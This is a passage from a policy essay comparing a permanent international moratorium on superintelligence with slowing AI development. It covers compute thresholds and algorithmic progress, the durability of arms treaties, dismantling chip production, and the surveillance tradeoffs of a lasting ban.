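- **General worries.** People turn against AI because of lost jobs, harm to children, deepfakes or fraud, and politicians respond with rules that also slow development. Public fears have held back nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. However, these coalitions may care more about how companies use AI than about what they develop.
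- **Fear of extinction.** A frightening incident or a convincing demonstration persuades the public or the president that AI itself is the danger. How people interpret the incident matters more than how well it supports the case for extinction. If they blame terrorists or China, the lesson may be that their own country needs better AI.
- **National security.** Officials conclude that superintelligence would threaten their country whoever built it, including their own government. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both argue along these lines. This route is the most fragile, since officials who come to believe that their data centres are safe from attack, or that China has hidden ones, may decide to race after all.

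The first route is open mainly before the valley, and only the third remains inside it. The argument's weakness is that "awake" covers awareness of both AI's power and its danger, and one can increase without the other. A government that learned about the danger first could perhaps avoid the valley. So campaigners should be careful about impressing officials with AI's future abilities unless they can also convince those officials that AI may be impossible to control.

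The events of 2026 give the argument some support. The Hugging Face attacks and similar incidents were a warning to Washington. Basu describes the accord, which leaves the companies to regulate themselves, as Washington's response. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using. The argument predicts this reaction from a government in the valley. The executive order that made "super intelligence" the official name for AI is little evidence of how awake the government is, because the term covers all AI.

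The public looks more worried than the government. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

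These polls suggest that the first two routes are open in the United States, but they don't measure how many people would base their vote on the issue or accept slower economic growth as a result. They also cover only one of the two countries that would have to slow.

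## What a permanent moratorium needs that slowing does not

If the United States and China did slow AI together for a few years, they still wouldn't have a permanent moratorium, and they might not be much closer to one. Gideon Futerman, who proposed separating the two ideas, thinks a slowdown could grow into an indefinite ban but wouldn't do so automatically. Futerman's contrast comes down to seven differences:

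| | Permanent moratorium | Slowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Countries have to agree on it | One country or company can start alone |
| Enforcement | Strict, perhaps backed by force or advanced AI | No threat of force needed |
| Sovereignty | An international body gains unprecedented powers | Resembles existing rules, such as those on nuclear energy |
| Motive | States see AI itself as a threat to their survival | Ordinary worries can be enough |
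| New technology | Has to work however people build AI | Has to work only on AI as people build it now |
| Coverage | Can't leave large gaps | Each measure helps even without the others |
| Verification | May need tools that don't exist yet | Existing tools will do |

A long slowdown raises much the same problems of agreement, enforcement and sovereignty as a moratorium. A country that pauses alone gains only as much time as its lead. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer pause needs most of the world to take part, whether or not people expect development to resume. Plan A, a slowdown, relies on foreign inspectors and on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres. It needs them for about ten years, while a moratorium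 needs them for as long as superintelligence remains dangerous.

A slowdown demands more than a permanent moratorium in one respect. When development resumes under an international agreement, somebody has to judge whether each new system is safe. Carlsmith points out that the evidence for this judgment may include a developer's most valuable methods. If Chinese officials helped to judge an American system, the United States would assume that its methods went to China, perhaps to a hidden project there. A permanent moratorium avoids this problem because there are no new systems to judge.

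Futerman's point about motive is more convincing. Ordinary worries about jobs or fraud can slow AI and may help to start a ban, but they are a poor basis for keeping one over generations, because governments could deal with unemployment or fraud in other ways. The case for a ban would also weaken if it worked, because after 30 years without incident a new president might well ask whether the danger had ever been real.

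A permanent moratorium also needs more complete coverage than a slowdown. Restricting 95% of the world's AI chips would still slow AI a lot, but a ban with that coverage could fail completely, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside it. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips in 2029. Just 5% of those could perform 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of a frontier training run, in about three hours.

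Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, partly disagrees with Futerman on verification, arguing that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because all of these require monitoring training. He makes an exception for governments that accept less assurance and rely, for example, on legal liability. So the less demanding kinds of slowing can use existing tools, while the more ambitious kinds need most of what a ban needs. A ban's tools also have to withstand decades of attempts to defeat them. If countries stopped trusting the monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, and they would then lose the use of existing AI as well.

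The largest difference is in how well each policy copes with new technology.

### Why a limit on compute wears out

Suppose better methods divide the compute that a given capability needs by *r* every year. If it needs *C* operations now, then after *t* years it needs

*C* / *r*^*t*

If a capability needs 10^26 operations now and methods become three times as efficient every year, it will need about 1.7 × 10^21 operations after ten years. If methods become three times as efficient only every three years, it will still need about 2.6 × 10^24.

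The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 performs about 10^22 operations a week, so it would take about 190 years to complete the original training run. After ten years of threefold annual progress, it would take a little over a day. After ten years at the slower pace, it would take five years.

Nobody knows the real rate of algorithmic progress very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, based on how fast the price fell for running openly available models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an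 80% interval from two to 50. The highest of these estimates, about 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given capability and depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

The draft treaty bans most training above 10^24 operations and requires approval above 10^22. This is how long those limits would stop somebody from reaching the 10^26 capability if governments never tightened them:

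| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it needs under 10^24 | Years until it needs under 10^22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.44 times (threefold every three years) | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These figures may be too pessimistic, because a ban on large training runs could itself slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In an example that Epoch AI reproduces, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM in a small experiment, and about a twenty-sixth as much in one 30 times larger. If nobody can train larger models, much of this kind of progress stops.

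The evidence is thin, though, because the study extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which people could keep improving under a compute limit. One way is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities and used only 3% of the compute. A ban that lets people keep using existing models still allows distillation, although distillation mostly copies abilities those models already have.

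Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Combined with threefold yearly progress in methods, this would cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $29 in ten years. At the slower pace for methods, the run would cost about $45,000, or $2.6 million if chips also stopped improving.

A lasting ban therefore has to restrict research on both methods and chips, while a two-year slowdown doesn't need to restrict either. If methods improved threefold each year, governments would have to lower a compute cap to a ninth of its starting level over the two years to keep it equally strict. That would be inconvenient, but they wouldn't have to inspect laboratories or home computers.

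### Limits on research and on small computers

As methods improve, inspectors also have to monitor smaller clusters. If the limit starts at 16 chips and has to shrink threefold a year, it reaches a single chip after two and a half years. If it has to shrink tenfold a year, it gets there in 14 months. After that, governments would have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose restricting research to avoid the need for it.

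Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A country might refuse to admit inspectors to classified laboratories, or researchers might move to countries that are hard to monitor. Developers could also learn to spread one training run across many small, legal clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but a competent group might evade both measures.

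A permanent ban is much harder to enforce once someone has trained a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, governments have to control who runs it. Deleting it wouldn't reassure rivals, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. The largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many chips.

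Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly dangerous successor. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their own research may already be close to meeting that definition. A slowdown can limit how a few companies use such models, but a permanent ban has to control everyone's use of them.

To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly working on better algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself".

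### Whether a halt would last

The AI Futures Project calls a long halt Plan S. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, it described Plan S as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. The main objection is that the agreement would probably break down and the race would start again.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the parties to an AI agreement should get what they want from it within a decade or two. Arms treaties lapse, and a covert project with 1.5% of the compute might succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Once a university can afford enough hardware to train dangerous AI, no agreement can work between countries that distrust each other, because anyone could hide a few machines.

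*AI 2040* estimates about a 48% chance that its own agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year. The agreement would then have a 14% chance of surviving 30 years intact and less than a 4% chance of surviving 50. For an even chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.7%.

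This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because governments can repair an impaired agreement, and one that has lasted ten years may be more stable than a new one. The estimate is also for Plan A, in which the growing stock of chips gives a country more to gain by breaking the deal. But countries under a halt give up more of the benefits of AI each year, which could make them less willing to stay.

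Earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technologies had mixed results:

| Restraint | How long it lasted | Cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International control of atomic energy | Never began: the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 | There was no agreement to break |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970, and without an end date since 1995 | Iraq had a secret weapons programme, and North Korea left and later tested a bomb |
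| START and New START | 1994 to 2009, then 2011 to 2026 | Inspections worked for most of that time, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | The United States left in 2018, after a little over two years | Iran kept to the main limits until after the United States left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975, without an end date | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |
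| Bans on cloning people | National laws, many from the late 1990s onwards | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |

A prohibition can stay in force for half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging case, since its members extended it indefinitely after its first 25 years. But it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have no such exception for the most powerful countries.

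The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on promises. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union hid a programme that employed tens of thousands of people for more than 15 years after the treaty took effect. A covert AI project might need less time than that. Unlike the convention, a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one successful violation.

The START treaties had much better inspections, and Barnett cites them as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive monitoring. But the treaties limited large arsenals, so a few hidden warheads would have changed little, while a hidden AI project would matter more.

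Bans on human cloning lasted without an international inspectorate, but few people wanted to do it and there was little money in it. Convergence Analysis notes that even nuclear weapons were easier to argue against than AI, because they had only a destructive use. Early efforts to control them also depended on a few leaders. The physicist Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in coordinating with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt deferred to Winston Churchill, who was opposed.

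### Dismantling chip production

The proposal to destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips is mainly meant to give governments 10 to 20 years to revive a failed agreement. Suppose an agreement has a 6.3% chance of breaking down each year, and governments revive it 70% of the time while the factories and machines are being rebuilt. The yearly chance of a lasting failure then falls to 1.9%, and the ban has an even chance of surviving about 36 years instead of 11, which is a large gain but still far from permanent.

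Scher and colleagues considered this option and agree that if the chips and their supply chain were decommissioned, a country that broke the agreement could need a decade or more to build what it required. They chose instead to rely on inspections and enforcement, leaving the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

The proposal's main advocate in the *AI 2040* discussion first guessed that it would make the stock market fall at most twice as far as Plan A would. Another reader objected that delaying enormous economic growth by 100 years must cost more than twice as much as delaying it by ten. The advocate accepted this in part, but still guessed that the crash when governments announced Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from full dismantling. If so, full dismantling would require governments to tolerate a crash two to three times as large as Plan A's.

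The advocate and a critic also disagree about whether countries would cheat. The advocate thinks spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a covert project, and doubts that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would start one. The critic replies that fear only lowers the level of AI that countries agree to allow, and that each country would still gain power by slightly exceeding it. The advocate answers that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them. That is true, but a permanent ban requires every future government of every capable country to keep its commitment.

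Destroying chip factories wouldn't remove the need to limit research, either. If half of a covert project's chips failed every three years while its methods became three times as efficient, its effective compute would still grow by 50% every three years. Its methods might not improve that fast, though, with so few chips for experiments.

### Whether permanence is desirable

A reader of Futerman's post argued that an indefinite moratorium would require either stopping scientific progress in general or eventually having governments watch every person and every computer, because AI becomes easier to build as science and technology advance. The reader considers either outcome an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, which includes losing most of what humanity could have achieved as well as extinction. But the reader thinks a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, provided people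 eventually lift it.

The reply in that discussion is that a moratorium is a form of differential technology development, and can last for as long as the tools and institutions that maintain it improve faster than the means of building superintelligence. Governments would have to slow one area of science drastically, but other fields could continue, with help from narrow AI. On this view, slower progress still allows a flourishing future, and a moratorium lasting well beyond a few decades would be very desirable if it were feasible.

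The faster methods and chips improve, the sooner the dilemma becomes serious. If research limits held progress to a factor of three every three years, the 10^26 capability would stay above the 10^22 threshold for about 25 years. Governments could probably maintain the moratorium for that long without watching everybody. Over a century, it is much harder to see how research on brains, statistics or computer graphics could continue freely without making AI easier to build. The condition given in the reply is the right one, but nobody has shown that monitoring tools would keep improving faster than the ways around them.

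The moral part of the dilemma is less convincing. A society that takes 1,000 years to develop technologies that superintelligence might have produced in ten still gets them, but later. It permanently loses only the technologies that people can't develop without superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about how many of those there are. They also disagree about whether reaching every possible technology is valuable in itself or only as a means to good lives.

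Permanent surveillance would be a more serious loss, because an institution strong enough to enforce a ban for centuries might also be strong enough to stop people from ending it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer their treaty to an unregulated race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a slowdown, which could also give governments time to prevent such a concentration of power.

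Much of this criticism doesn't apply to their treaty, because it isn't meant to last forever. The criticism does apply to a moratorium that nobody could lift, or that people never intended to lift.

### From slowing to a moratorium

Futerman suggests that a moratorium could start weak. At first it would only have to stop superintelligence built with something like today's methods, and its institutions could grow stronger later. Whether a slowdown makes a good start depends on the measures that governments choose:

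| Slowing measure | What it contributes to a later moratorium |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking chips and building location checks into new ones | Much of what inspectors would need |
| Controlling exports of chipmaking equipment | Fewer factories to monitor |
| Auditing how companies use their compute | Experienced auditors and good records, but only for the companies covered |
| Making companies wait before using new models | Very little |
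| Legal liability, or a fall in investment | Very little |
| Plan A | Inspectors and monitored sites, along with far more chips and widely known methods |

Barnett recommends several of these steps because they keep a halt possible without committing anyone to it. Governments could discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and let those buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead. The buyers would still have access to AI, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. The United States and China could also tell each other where their major data centres are.

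Some slowing measures could make a moratorium harder. If governments expect a ban, they may stockpile chips before it starts. A research cap gives companies a reason to look for methods that use less compute, and those methods would weaken a later limit. A slow, popular spread of AI through the economy might leave more people dependent on further progress, and so less willing to stop it.

The actions that only a moratorium needs are mostly political and legal. Governments have to prohibit some research on algorithms and chips, admit foreign inspectors to military sites, and act against countries that refuse to join. Someone also needs the authority to keep tightening the limits for decades. If the ban is meant to end, people need a trusted way to decide when.

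Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control agreements often have. The easier steps would then do more than save time. But no stage commits governments to the next one, and governments can't postpone the hardest steps indefinitely. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, then after four years a group with 16 chips could match today's 10^26 FLOP training run in about a week.
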